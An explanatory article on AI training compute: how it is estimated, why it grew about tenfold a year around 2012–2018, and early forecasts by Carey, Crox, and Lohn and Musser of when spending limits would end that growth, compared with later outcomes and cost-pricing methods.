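# How long growth in AI training compute can be paid for by rising spending

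## Training compute and the money behind it

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Since about 2012, the training compute of leading models has grown much faster than the price of computing has fallen, and developers have made up the difference by spending more. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that Anthropic, a leading AI developer, spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure of all kinds in 2023 and was spending close to $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. No company or government can raise its spending at such a pace indefinitely, and since 2018 several analysts have tried to work out how many more years of growth the available money can buy.

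### Counting the operations

A modern AI model is a neural network: a very long series of multiplications and additions whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. To train it, a computer runs examples through the network, compares the output with the right answer and changes the parameters slightly to shrink the error, over and over. Each multiplication or addition counts as one floating-point operation, or FLOP. (FLOP/s, with a stroke, is a speed: operations per second.)

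One way to estimate the total is to start from the model's design. When the network processes an example, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working backward through the network to find out how each parameter should change costs about four more. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the public database of models that this research group maintains, gives the resulting rule for language models:

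training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training examples × epochs

An epoch is one pass through all the training data. For a language model, an example is a token, which is a word or part of a word. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens for one epoch takes about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

If a developer has not published a model's design, an analyst can estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed the chips reach in practice. Epoch AI puts this share, called utilization, at 30 to 50 percent for large runs, because chips lose time waiting for data from memory and from each other. For ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, the developer reported about 2,500 days of work by a single Nvidia V100 chip. At 125 trillion operations per second and 30 percent utilization, that comes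 to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

These figures are rough. Epoch AI considers its best-documented estimates accurate to within a factor of three, and its most speculative ones, including the one for OpenAI's GPT-4, accurate only to within a factor of about 31. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* defines training compute as the operations needed to train the final version of a model, so the figures omit earlier experiments and discarded attempts, which developers also pay for.

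### Why developers want more of it

Most of the computing that goes into a language model has traditionally gone into pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Its average prediction error, the loss, falls as the model gains parameters and reads more text, both of which require more compute. Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many techniques developers use to give models particular skills mostly harness an intelligence that comes from this one simple process. His counterpart at Anthropic, Jared Kaplan (2026), adds in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that researchers can use the loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

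Training compute and model ability were more closely linked a few years ago than they are now. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pretraining took up 90 to 99 percent of training compute, and more of it reliably produced a stronger model, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now also rely heavily on other methods, such as training one model on the output of another or having a model practice long chains of reasoning. These methods sometimes use a great deal of compute too, but the usual counts often exclude it. Epoch AI still considers pretraining compute a primary driver of what models can do.

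### OpenAI's 2018 analysis

The early estimates of how long the growth could last all start from one set of measurements, OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez. They collected well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time and were described in enough detail to estimate how much. For most results, they counted operations from the model's design. For the rest, they calculated compute from the chips used and the running time, usually assuming 33 percent utilization, and in most cases they checked the estimate with the researchers. They aimed to be right within a factor of two or three.

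Their unit was the petaflop/s-day, which is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or about 10^20 operations. The two methods can agree closely. For AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that begins their modern series, the training time of five to six days on two graphics chips (GPUs) gives 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, and counting the operations directly gives 0.0054. Different analysts' estimates can also be close. For the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most later language models, OpenAI estimated 0.089 petaflop/s-days, or about 7.7 × 10^18 operations, and Epoch AI estimated 7.0 × 10^18.

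AlphaGo Zero, a program from the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used the most training compute in the series. Ryan Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, puts the figure at 1,860 petaflop/s-days. That is more than 300,000 times the figure for AlexNet, which came only about five years earlier. The best-fitting line doubled every 3.43 months, which OpenAI first gave as 3.5 months and later as 3.4. (The 3.5 figure still appears in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018).) Either way, compute grew a little more than tenfold a year. If it had doubled every two years, the common reading of Moore's law for computer chips, it would have grown sevenfold over the whole period.

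Training compute had grown at about that slower pace for half a century. In an addendum with data going back to 1959, OpenAI found that it doubled roughly every two years until 2012, in step with improvements in hardware. Growth sped up when researchers began to use many chips at once. Between 2012 and 2014, most of the results in the series used one to eight GPUs, and between 2014 and 2016 the large ones used 10 to 100. Then new methods for dividing up the work, together with Google's own AI chips (TPUs), made much larger training runs possible. OpenAI attributed the trend partly to custom hardware, but mainly to researchers who kept finding ways to spread a training run over more chips and were willing to pay for them.

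One of OpenAI's calculations illustrates this. In a project called neural architecture search, researchers had a computer try out 12,800 network designs, which kept 800 GPUs busy for 28 days. That is about 2,000 times as much chip time as AlexNet took, on chips that were only about 2.7 times as fast. Nearly all of the roughly 5,300-fold increase in compute therefore came from paying for more chips for longer.

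OpenAI expected the growth to last, and thought it could continue "for several more years" given enough economic incentive. Start-ups were designing chips specially for AI, and the new methods of running work in parallel could be combined. Most of the world's neural-network computing still went into serving users, so companies could use existing chips for training or afford many more. Cost would eventually limit the growth, but the hardware for the largest runs had cost only single-digit millions of dollars to buy, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. OpenAI therefore thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop in the short term.

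According to the same analysis, compute is one of several inputs to AI progress, along with data and better algorithms. The work in the transformer paper, for example, took about one twenty-thousandth of the compute used for AlphaGo Zero.

### Splitting the growth into money and price

The compute that goes into a training run equals the money spent on it multiplied by the amount of computation that a dollar buys, which economists call price-performance. Growth rates multiply in the same way:

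growth in compute = spending growth × yearly gain in price-performance

Growth in spending equals growth in compute divided by the gain in price-performance. Carey took the growth in compute, about tenfold a year, from OpenAI. He took the gain in price-performance from *Recent trend in the cost of computing* by AI Impacts, a group that gathers evidence for forecasts about AI. The computing power a dollar bought had risen tenfold about every four years over the previous quarter century, but more slowly in recent years. AI Impacts found a recent tenfold gain every 10 to 16 years based on the specifications and launch prices of graphics chips, and every 12 years based on a commercial speed test. Carey used 4 and 12 years as the ends of his range.

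| Time for compute per dollar to rise tenfold | Yearly gain in price-performance | Spending growth behind a tenfold yearly rise in compute | Share of the growth due to spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.78-fold | 5.6-fold | 75% |
| 12 years | 1.21-fold | 8.3-fold | 92% |

The last column measures growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. If compute rises by one order of magnitude in a year and cheaper hardware accounts for a quarter of that, spending has to account for the other three quarters. The growth was "spending-driven" in this sense. If budgets had stayed flat, compute would have grown by only 21 to 78 percent a year, and one year's actual growth would have taken 4 to 12 years.

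Later measurements of hardware prices fall inside Carey's range. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* reports that performance per dollar rises tenfold in 8.2 years for graphics chips in general and in 6.9 years for those used in machine learning. For AI chips sold since 2023, Epoch AI finds a gain of about 49 percent a year, or tenfold in just under six years. Training compute has grown more slowly since the period that OpenAI studied, at about 4.2-fold a year from 2018 by Epoch AI's estimate. Carey's range could miss gains from a switch to chips designed for AI, or to less precise arithmetic, because the AI Impacts figures behind it are for graphics chips doing ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

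### Research budgets, capital expenditure and free cash flow

Any estimate of how far spending can rise has to specify which money it counts, and company accounts include several possible measures. An invented firm, Fernway, illustrates the differences. In one year, its customers pay it $100 million. It spends $50 million on staff and running costs outside research, and pays its researchers $20 million. At the start of the year, it also buys $40 million of chips, which it expects to use for four years, half of them for research and half for serving customers.

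The $40 million is capital expenditure, money spent on assets that last. Fernway pays all of it now, but accountants spread the cost over the chips' four-year life, recording $10 million a year as depreciation.

Fernway's research budget, the research and development expense it reports for the year, is $25 million, made up of $20 million for researchers and $5 million of depreciation on the half of its chips used for research. Real firms divide their costs similarly. Alphabet, Google's parent company, counts both staff pay and the use of technical infrastructure in the shared research costs of developing its general AI models, according to its *Information about Segments and Geographic Areas*. Its *FAQs and General Information* also lists depreciation of technical infrastructure among the costs of earning revenue.

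Free cash flow is the cash a firm's operations bring in, minus its capital expenditure. Fernway took in $100 million and paid $70 million in running costs and wages, so its operations brought in $30 million. After the $40 million it spent on chips, its free cash flow is minus $10 million. But its profit before taxes is $20 million, because only $10 million of the chips' price counts against this year as depreciation. Converting profit to cash requires adding depreciation back, as the SEC, the American securities regulator, does in a sample cash flow statement for small companies.

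Fernway is thus profitable but short of cash, and must draw on savings, borrow, or sell shares to cover the gap. Little of this gap is visible in its research budget, because only $5 million of the $20 million it paid for research chips appears in the year's research expense. If it had rented the same computing from a cloud provider, it would normally have counted the rent in its research budget in the year it used the chips, with no large payment at the start.

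The price of a single training run depends on the same distinction. A two-month run uses only a small part of its chips' working life. For this reason, OpenAI noted that the largest runs cost much less than the millions paid for the hardware, when that purchase price is spread over the hardware's life.

### The argument in outline

The case for an early end to the growth, as it stood by 2019, consists of five claims.

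1. Most of the growth in training compute comes from rising spending and only a small part from cheaper hardware.
2. Budgets are finite. Even the richest company or government has some largest sum that it could put into training a model.
3. Firms hold their research budgets roughly constant from year to year.
4. More money for training compute must therefore come out of other research, a cut known as displacement.
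5. Firms are reluctant to make such cuts, so the growth will end soon, before spending reaches the largest sum that they could afford.

Rising spending and finite budgets alone imply an upper limit on how long this growth can last, which Carey put at 3.5 to 10 years from 2018, depending on who pays and how fast hardware improves. Limited research budgets and the displacement of other research would end it sooner. Suppose Fernway spends $1 million of its $25 million research budget on its largest training run. If spending on that run grows at the rates in the table, it will cost $5.6 million to $8.3 million the next year, and with a constant budget the firm will have to take the additional $4.6 million to $7.3 million from its other research. A year later the run will cost $32 million to $68 million, more than the entire research budget.

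## Calculating how many years the spending can grow

To work out how long spending can keep growing, an analyst needs three numbers: the present cost of the largest training run, the factor by which that cost rises each year, and the ceiling, which is the most that anyone could pay for such a run. If a run costs P today and its cost multiplies by g every year, it will cost P × g^t after t years. Setting this equal to the ceiling and solving for t gives the formula behind the early estimates:

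years left = log(ceiling / present cost) / log(yearly spending growth)

With logarithms in base ten, the numerator is the number of factors of ten between the present cost and the ceiling, and the denominator is the number of factors of ten by which spending grows each year. Fernway, the invented firm, has a research budget 25 times the cost of its largest run, or 1.40 factors of ten. If the cost rises 8.3-fold a year (0.92 factors of ten), a single run will take up the whole budget after 1.5 years. If it rises 5.6-fold a year (0.75 factors of ten), this will take 1.9 years.

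The ceiling may move too. If Fernway's research budget grows while the cost of its runs climbs toward it, only the difference in pace closes the gap, and the formula becomes

years left = log(ceiling / present cost) / log(spending growth / ceiling growth)

If Fernway's research budget grows 20 percent a year, the cost of training will reach the ceiling in 1.7 to 2.1 years. If the budget grew as fast as spending on training, the divisor would be log 1, which is zero, and the cost would never reach the ceiling.

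### Carey's estimate of July 2018

Carey used the simpler formula, with a fixed ceiling. He started from OpenAI's 3.5-month doubling time, at which compute rises tenfold in 0.97 years. He calculated that if hardware becomes ten times cheaper in 12 years, the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.13 years, so spending was growing 7.7-fold a year. If hardware becomes ten times cheaper in 4 years, the cost was rising tenfold every 1.39 years, and spending was growing 5.2-fold a year.

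Carey makes a small error in this step. He found that compute took 0.97 years to rise tenfold, but then used 0.97 as the number of tenfold increases per year, which should be 1 / 0.97, or 1.03. Correcting this gives 1.05 and 1.28 years per tenfold rise in cost, and shortens each of his estimates by only 7 to 8 percent. The figures below are his published ones or are derived from them.

Carey used $10 million as the present cost, a rough figure for AlphaGo Zero that includes the experiments before the final training run. He based it on two pieces of evidence. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had said that the hardware cost as much as $35 million, but other DeepMind projects used it too, so AlphaGo Zero's share was perhaps $10 million to $30 million. The final run alone would also have cost $35 million at the $6.50 an hour that Google charged the public for its AI chips. Carey guessed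 that Google's internal costs were about a tenth of its public prices, which made the final run about $3 million and the whole project $3 million to $10 million. Starting from $3 million would lengthen the estimates by only seven to nine months, and starting from $35 million would shorten them by about as much.

The spending ceiling depends on who pays. Amazon and Google had research budgets of $22.6 billion and $16.6 billion, so Carey assumed that the largest private experiment could cost $20 billion. For the US government, he looked at the Manhattan Project, which cost nearly 1 percent of a year's gross domestic product (GDP) in total, and the Apollo program, at the height of which NASA spent about 0.5 percent of GDP a year. One percent of US GDP in 2018 was about $200 billion.

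| Ceiling for one experiment | Multiple of $10 million | Years left if hardware gets ten times cheaper in 12 years | Years left if it does so in 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion (a tenth of a large research budget) | 200 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| $20 billion (a whole research budget) | 2,000 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| $200 billion (1 percent of US GDP) | 20,000 | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| $1 trillion (the world's yearly spending on hardware) | 100,000 | 5.6 | 7.0 |

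Carey calculated the rows for $20 billion and $200 billion. The other two rows use his growth rates with different ceilings. At these rates, spending would take at most seven years to reach even the $1 trillion that OpenAI had cited as a distant limit.

The table includes gradual declines in hardware prices, but a new kind of chip might also bring a sudden drop. If it made computing 1,000 times cheaper on top of the usual trend, the same money would buy 1,000 times as much compute, enough for another 3.4 to 4.2 years of growth. Adding this to the government's 6 years gives the upper end of Carey's overall range of 3.5 to 10 years. Carey noted that for growth to continue much longer than a decade, economic output would have to start growing tenfold or more every year, which means the ceiling in the formula would have to rise about as fast as the spending.

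He presented all of these figures as upper bounds. The growth could stop sooner, for example if AI research proved less economically useful than expected.

### Brockman's forecast of five more years

Two weeks before Carey's post, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and chief technology officer, testified at a U.S. House hearing that OpenAI expected compute to keep doubling every three and a half months for the next five years using proven hardware technologies. Five years at that pace would multiply compute about 145,000 times. Brockman compared this to a phone battery that already lasts 800 years improving over five years to last 100 million years.

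At Carey's rates, such a run would have cost between $39 billion and $270 billion in mid-2023. Carey called the forecast bold. He calculated that private organizations would have dropped out before the five years were over, and that the government could have kept up for at most one more year.

Brockman's written statement to the same hearing, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman* (2018), makes a weaker claim about the next five years. It says OpenAI expected the trend to continue, but for those five years it claims only that existing methods of computing allow "substantial increases in compute each year". Brockman based his optimism on the same technical developments as OpenAI's analysis, and the statement doesn't estimate what the runs would cost.

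### Crox's later starting date

In *On AI and Compute* (March 2019), a forum writer called Crox kept Carey's rates but estimated that companies the size of Google and Amazon could fund the growth for only about 2.5 more years. Carey had counted from the date of his post, although his starting cost came from AlphaGo Zero, an experiment from October 2017. Crox counted from AlphaGo Zero and subtracted the year and a half that had passed since, which turns 3.7 to 4.6 years into 2.2 to 3.1.

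The subtraction is correct only if spending kept rising during that year and a half. Crox lacked good data and assumed that it had, but warned that firms might already have fallen behind the trend. On this assumption, a project with 100 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero would have cost about $700 million in late 2019. Crox thought Google could afford this, but that 2.5 years was probably too long because firms might hold their research budgets roughly constant.

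One reader objected that heavy demand for AI chips would lead manufacturers to build more factories, and that chips tend to get cheaper as cumulative production grows. Crox agreed that prices for AI chips might fall faster than the general trend for a while. That would not have sustained the growth, because the gains that Epoch AI later measured for AI chips still lie within Carey's range.

### How much the ceiling matters

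A company is very unlikely to spend its whole research budget on one experiment. Suppose it is willing to spend a tenth, or $2 billion out of $20 billion. The spending limit is then ten times lower, and at Carey's rates, with costs rising five- to eightfold a year, the growth ends only 1.1 to 1.4 years sooner. Much of the early argument was about how far firms would let training displace other research, but at these rates that choice makes little difference to how long the growth can last.

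The growth rate matters much more, and it also determines how much the ceiling matters. Here is the same climb from $10 million at several speeds:

| Yearly spending growth | Years to reach $20 billion | Years lost if the ceiling is $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 7.7-fold | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| 5.2-fold | 4.6 | 1.4 |
| 3-fold | 6.9 | 2.1 |
| 2-fold | 11.0 | 3.3 |
| 1.6-fold | 16.2 | 4.9 |

Growth in the ceiling also matters more when spending grows slowly. If research budgets rise 20 percent a year, Carey's estimate for private companies gets four to seven months longer. If spending on training grows only 1.6-fold a year, the same rise in budgets adds ten years. Analysts who expect slow growth therefore have to know how large the ceiling is and whether it moves, but these matter little if growth is very fast.

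### Lohn and Musser's dates

The most detailed of the early calculations came in January 2022 from Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. Their brief, *AI and Compute*, has the same title as OpenAI's analysis. They projected the cost of the largest training run into the future and noted when it would pass the cost of some famous public projects, but they did not settle on a single ceiling.

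Lohn and Musser assumed that compute would keep doubling every 3.4 months, the rate OpenAI had found, and they counted only the cost of the training itself. They used Google's rental price for its AI chips. At the chips' advertised top speed, one petaflop/s-day took about 57 hours and cost about $450. This figure is too low because it assumes full utilization. At that price, training GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, would have cost $1.65 million, but Lohn and Musser thought $4.6 million was more accurate. They chose low prices to avoid exaggerating how soon the money would run out.

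By the end of 2021, the trend called for a model of just over a million petaflop/s-days, at a cost of more than $450 million. If prices stayed the same, the next models on the line would cost as much as

- the National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory for fusion research ($3.5 billion), by October 2022
- the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023
- a year of the Apollo program, scaled to the size of today's economy ($450 billion), by October 2024
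- the entire GDP of the United States by June 2026.

The formula reproduces these dates. A 3.4-month doubling time means 11.5-fold growth a year, or 1.06 factors of ten. At that rate, growing spending from $450 million to $450 billion, or by three factors of ten, takes 2.8 years, starting from the end of 2021.

Lohn and Musser put the cost of Apollo at 2.2 percent of GDP a year, while Carey put NASA's whole budget in those years at about 0.5 percent. The first figure is about four times the second, so using it as the ceiling lets spending double two more times, which takes seven months.

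Lower prices would not have delayed the limit much either. Lohn and Musser found that the cost would pass US GDP in November 2026 instead of June if the compute a dollar buys doubled every four years, and in May 2027 if it doubled every two years. They also calculated when the supply of chips would limit the trend. By the end of 2025, a single model on the trend line would have needed every AI chip in every cloud data center for three years. If their count of chips was ten times too low, that point would come one year later.

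They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years and might already have broken. GPT-3 used about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, while the trend line for its release date was at 20,000. In 2021, a group planning a trillion-parameter model estimated that training it would take 42,000 petaflop/s-days. If that model had been released in October 2021, it would have been a year behind the trend line.

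### The stall after 2018

Nine months before that brief, Alex Lyzhov concluded in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) that the trend had ended around the time OpenAI published it. He added the largest experiments since then to OpenAI's chart. Compute for the largest run had doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once between 2018 and 2021. Returning to the trend would have required around 100 times the compute of GPT-3, which he estimated would cost between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion.

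*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) reports that, by Lyzhov's estimates, GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. By the figures that Carey and CSET used for the two models, it used about twice as much. The models came out about 31 months apart. If compute had doubled every 3.5 months, it would have grown about 460-fold in that time.

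Lyzhov's conclusion that growth had stalled depended partly on the estimate for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. AlphaStar trained many versions of itself against each other, and DeepMind's first description of the training was ambiguous. A commenter on Lyzhov's post pointed to an earlier calculation, which assumed that 600 versions each trained for 14 days and arrived at 2.4 × 10^24 operations, enough to roughly continue the trend. Lyzhov replied that the 14 days covered all the versions together. He used DeepMind's later paper, which describes 12 types of player and 44 days of training, and got 2 × 10^23. Another reader then noticed that he had counted single chips as boards that hold several, and lowered the figure to 6 × 10^22. The corrections supported Lyzhov's conclusion, because the final figure meant that AlphaStar used less compute than AlphaGo Zero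 had two years earlier.

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 well-known systems, about three times as many as anyone had before, and found no slowdown in most of the field, where training compute kept doubling every five to six months. They treated a small group of exceptionally large models, beginning with DeepMind's AlphaGo in late 2015, as a separate trend. In this group, compute doubled every three months until the end of 2017, and then every nine months until early 2022. Over the whole period it doubled about every ten months, or grew 2.3-fold a year, but this estimate is based on only 16 models, so the true doubling time could be anywhere from 8 to 17 months.

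This also helps to explain why OpenAI's trend was so steep. Sevilla and colleagues favor the view that OpenAI drew one line from ordinary models in the early years to unusually well-funded ones at the end. Around 2016, a few companies decided to spend far more on a single model than anyone had before, and OpenAI treated this jump as steady growth. If so, Carey, Crox, and Lohn and Musser all projected a one-time jump as if firms would repeat it every year. Sevilla and colleagues are not certain that the large models form a separate group, and with so few of them the slower growth might be noise. But their version predicted the years after 2017 better than a single line did.

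Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. The record for the most compute used in training could barely rise despite this growth because AlphaGo Zero had used far more than other models of its time, and they were still catching up.

### Comparing the forecasts with the outcome

| Forecast | What it implied | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Brockman's spoken testimony, June 2018 | Compute doubles every 3.5 months until mid-2023 | Less than one doubling from 2018 to 2021 |
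| Carey, July 2018 | Companies drop out by early 2022 to early 2023 at the latest | The growth stopped at about the time he wrote |
| Crox, March 2019 | Companies drop out by about late 2021 at the latest | The growth had already stopped |
| Lohn and Musser, January 2022 | The trend breaks by 2024 or early 2025 at the latest, if it has not already | It had already broken, and later growth was slower |

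Only Brockman's spoken forecast was wrong outright. The stall does not refute his written claim, which was about what the technology allowed, because nobody tried to keep up the old pace. The other three forecasts gave the latest possible date for the growth to end, so an earlier end does not contradict them.

They were less accurate as forecasts of what companies would spend. Carey's trend, counted from AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, led to a $20 billion experiment in 2021 or 2022 that would have used about 10^27 operations. In early 2022, the trend line that Sevilla and colleagues fitted to record-setting models had reached about 10^24, a thousandth of that. In early 2026, a frontier run cost roughly $500 million, a fortieth of Carey's ceiling for private spending. Lohn and Musser's line had passed $500 million around the start of 2022.

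From $10 million in late 2017 to $500 million in early 2026, cost grew by an average of about 1.6-fold a year, against Carey's five- to eightfold. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because his $10 million includes earlier experiments and the $500 million is for a final run. Starting from his $3 million for AlphaGo Zero's final run alone, the average is about 1.9-fold. The pace also changed over the period. Sevilla and colleagues cite outside estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for AlphaStar in 2019 and $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020, so the cost of the best-known runs may have fallen for a few years. With Carey's $3 million for AlphaGo Zero, it was closer to flat. From GPT-3 to early 2026, growth recovered to about 2.3-fold a year, still well below Carey's rate.

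The early calculations were right that the old pace could not last. If costs had kept rising at Carey's rates, a single training run in early 2026 would have cost at least $9 trillion, or more than $200 trillion at his higher rate. No plausible error in the starting cost, chip prices or spending ceiling would make that affordable. Ben Garfinkel's *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* (2019) used the same conclusion to argue that OpenAI's data could just as well be a reason to expect highly capable AI later.

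But the formula only finds the date on which the money would run out if companies kept multiplying their spending by the same factor, so it could not predict when or why the growth would end. Companies stopped increasing their spending at that rate when the largest run cost about one two-thousandth of what Carey thought they could pay. Even the experiment that Lyzhov said would have restored the trend in 2021 would have cost at most $1.5 billion, less than a tenth of the research budget that Amazon or Google already had in 2017.

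Jerome Pesenti, who led AI at Facebook, nevertheless said in 2019 that companies like his and Google were already reaching the most compute they could afford for one experiment, according to a news report excerpted in Slashdot's *AI Has a Compute Dependency Problem, Facebook VP Says*. Presumably he meant the most that a company could justify spending on one experiment, given what it expected to learn or earn from it, since no single run was about to use up the research budget. A commenter on Lyzhov's post similarly argued that research money is finite and that a very large model needs a purpose, either as a product or as an experiment in which size matters.

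Sevilla and colleagues list several possible causes of the slowdown. Chips were scarce between 2020 and 2022, and graphics cards sold for up to three times their list price in Germany and Austria. Splitting a very large model across thousands of chips took engineering skills that few teams had. Companies may also have trained large models without publishing them, in which case growth slowed less than the published models suggest. Budgets may still have limited growth, but at a lower level than Carey assumed. OpenAI had received $500 million in cloud computing credits from Microsoft. If it had no other money for computing, no training run could have cost more than that, and if the credits had to pay for many experiments, each could have used only a small share. At Carey's rates, spending would rise from $10 million to $500 million in about two years, and to his own ceiling of $20 billion in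 about four.

The evidence does not show which of these causes mattered most. All of them affect the growth rate, which the early estimates treated as fixed but which depends on decisions companies make for each new model. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, investors could in theory pay for several more tenfold increases, but because the returns are uncertain, they spend a moderate amount, see what the product earns and then decide about the next step.

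Companies can also spend new money on computing other than their largest training run. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for training and research, according to Epoch AI. This is 500 times Carey's estimate for the whole AlphaGo Zero project, although it covers a year of a company's work rather than one project. Spending on research compute can therefore be much closer to a company's limits than the price of its largest training run suggests. An estimate of the years left has to use the same kind of spending for the present cost, the growth rate and the ceiling.

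## Measuring the growth and the cost of training

OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024. About $5 billion of that went to research compute, including about $500 million for the final training runs of the models it released. Any of these three figures could serve as the present cost in the formula. If spending grows 3.5-fold a year, it takes 2.1 years to rise from $500 million to $7 billion, so the choice of starting figure can shift an estimate by that much. Spending on final runs, on research compute and on computing overall has also grown at different rates, especially since 2025.

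### Final training runs

The compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2020. The most recent estimate, in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, is fivefold a year for language models, or a doubling every 5.2 months and an increase of about 10,000 times since 2020.

AlphaGo Zero, where Carey's calculation started, is not part of this trend. Epoch AI's analysis of frontier models in general also excludes AlphaGo Zero and a related program, AlphaGo Master, because they played games and spent most of their compute simulating matches to generate training data. Including them makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterward. The reason for excluding them has weakened because developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever worked. Much of the compute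 goes into generating those attempts.

The cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, according to *Trends in AI*. Multiplying this by the 1.49-fold yearly gain in price-performance since 2023 gives 5.2-fold yearly growth in compute, close to the fivefold growth that Epoch AI measured. Spending therefore accounts for about 78 percent of the growth, measured in orders of magnitude, which is near the lower end of the 75 to 92 percent implied by Carey's figures. The share can differ widely in a single year because chips improve in jumps. Price-performance was nearly flat until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

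Developers got the extra compute by using more chips, better chips and longer runs. Epoch AI attributes about 40 percent of the growth to the number of chips, or 48 percent if it looks only at the five largest models. In a separate analysis, it attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer runs, which leaves roughly a quarter for better chips. Developers may also have kept their chips busier, but Epoch AI had utilization figures for only 22 models, and the improvement it found (about 1.1-fold a year) was too small and uncertain to include.

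Using more chips or running them for longer raises the cost of training in proportion. A better chip usually costs more than the one it replaces, but does more work per dollar. This is why splitting the growth by hardware and splitting it by money give similar results, with around three-quarters of the growth requiring extra spending. Since 2020, runs have become about 1.4 times as long each year, which would explain only a fifth of a fivefold annual rise in compute, so longer runs probably contributed more before 2020 than after. Runs can't keep getting longer for much more time, because those of more than about nine months are probably uneconomic.

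### The change in 2025 and 2026

Each of OpenAI's numbered GPT models used to be about 100 times larger than the last. If GPT-5, released in the summer of 2025, had followed this pattern, its pretraining would have taken about 10^27 operations. Instead, it used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI figures cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

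A shortage of chips was one limit on the size of OpenAI's training runs in early 2025. According to comments made to the publication Transformer, OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of that year, and a run of 10^27 operations would have needed at least 200,000 of them and probably more. OpenAI would likely have had to commit about half its chips for three months, when it also needed them to serve users and run experiments. To keep making each new model 100 times larger than the last, a company has to expand its computing capacity tenfold a year if it releases a model every two years, and nearly fivefold a year if it waits three.

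GPT-4.5 had disappointed many people, and You believes that OpenAI itself considered it worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic. OpenAI also had a cheaper way to improve its models. For a time, reinforcement learning on an existing model gave gains comparable to those from more pretraining, at a tiny fraction of the cost. That advantage was already shrinking in 2025 as companies put more compute into reinforcement learning. Since the comparison between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 covers only pretraining, it may exaggerate the drop in total training compute.

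According to Kaplan, most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10^26 operations, and outside estimates of their compute have typically been too high. If compute had grown fivefold a year from GPT-3, a leading model in mid-2026 would have used about 5 × 10^27 operations, at least 50 times as much. GPT-3 was large for its time, and other companies may train larger models than Anthropic does, but it is hard to explain so wide a gap with those two factors alone. If analysts have also overestimated the compute of other companies that don't publish their figures, the fivefold trend overstates recent growth.

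The largest runs may start growing again. You expected the first pretraining run of 10^27 operations in 2027, once new data centers made it practical. But a company's largest run no longer has to grow each year for its models to improve.

### Three ways to price a run

Companies seldom publish what a training run costs, so analysts usually calculate it from the number of operations. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, multiply the chip-hours that a run needs by the price of renting a chip for an hour:

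cost = operations / (top speed of one chip × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The 3,600 converts seconds into hours. The chips in Denain and Wu's study are a version of Nvidia's H100 with a top speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent utilization in pretraining and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. With these figures, a run of exactly 10^26 operations costs between $120 million and $560 million, almost a fivefold range.

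Reinforcement learning widens the range of costs further, because chips reach a smaller share of their top speed while a model generates its attempts. Denain and Wu put this share at 5 to 20 percent in their main text and 1 to 10 percent in their appendix. At 5 percent, each operation costs five times as much as at 25 percent. As developers shift compute toward reinforcement learning, the number of operations becomes a worse guide to what they pay.

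A company that owns its chips can also price a training run by the share of the chips' cost that the run uses up, or by their whole purchase price, instead of by rent. To compare these methods, suppose a developer uses a tenth of a one-gigawatt data center for three months. The whole data center costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's chips provided as much computing power per gigawatt as about 920,000 H100s, based on figures in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). At that ratio, a tenth of a gigawatt is equivalent to 92,000 H100s, which would perform about 2 × 10^26 operations in three months at 30 percent utilization.

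| Way of pricing the run | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full purchase | A tenth of $38 billion | $3.8 billion |
| Share of hardware cost | Three months out of a five-year life, plus operating costs | $210 million |
| Rental | 200 million chip-hours at $1.50 to $3.00 | $300 million to $600 million |

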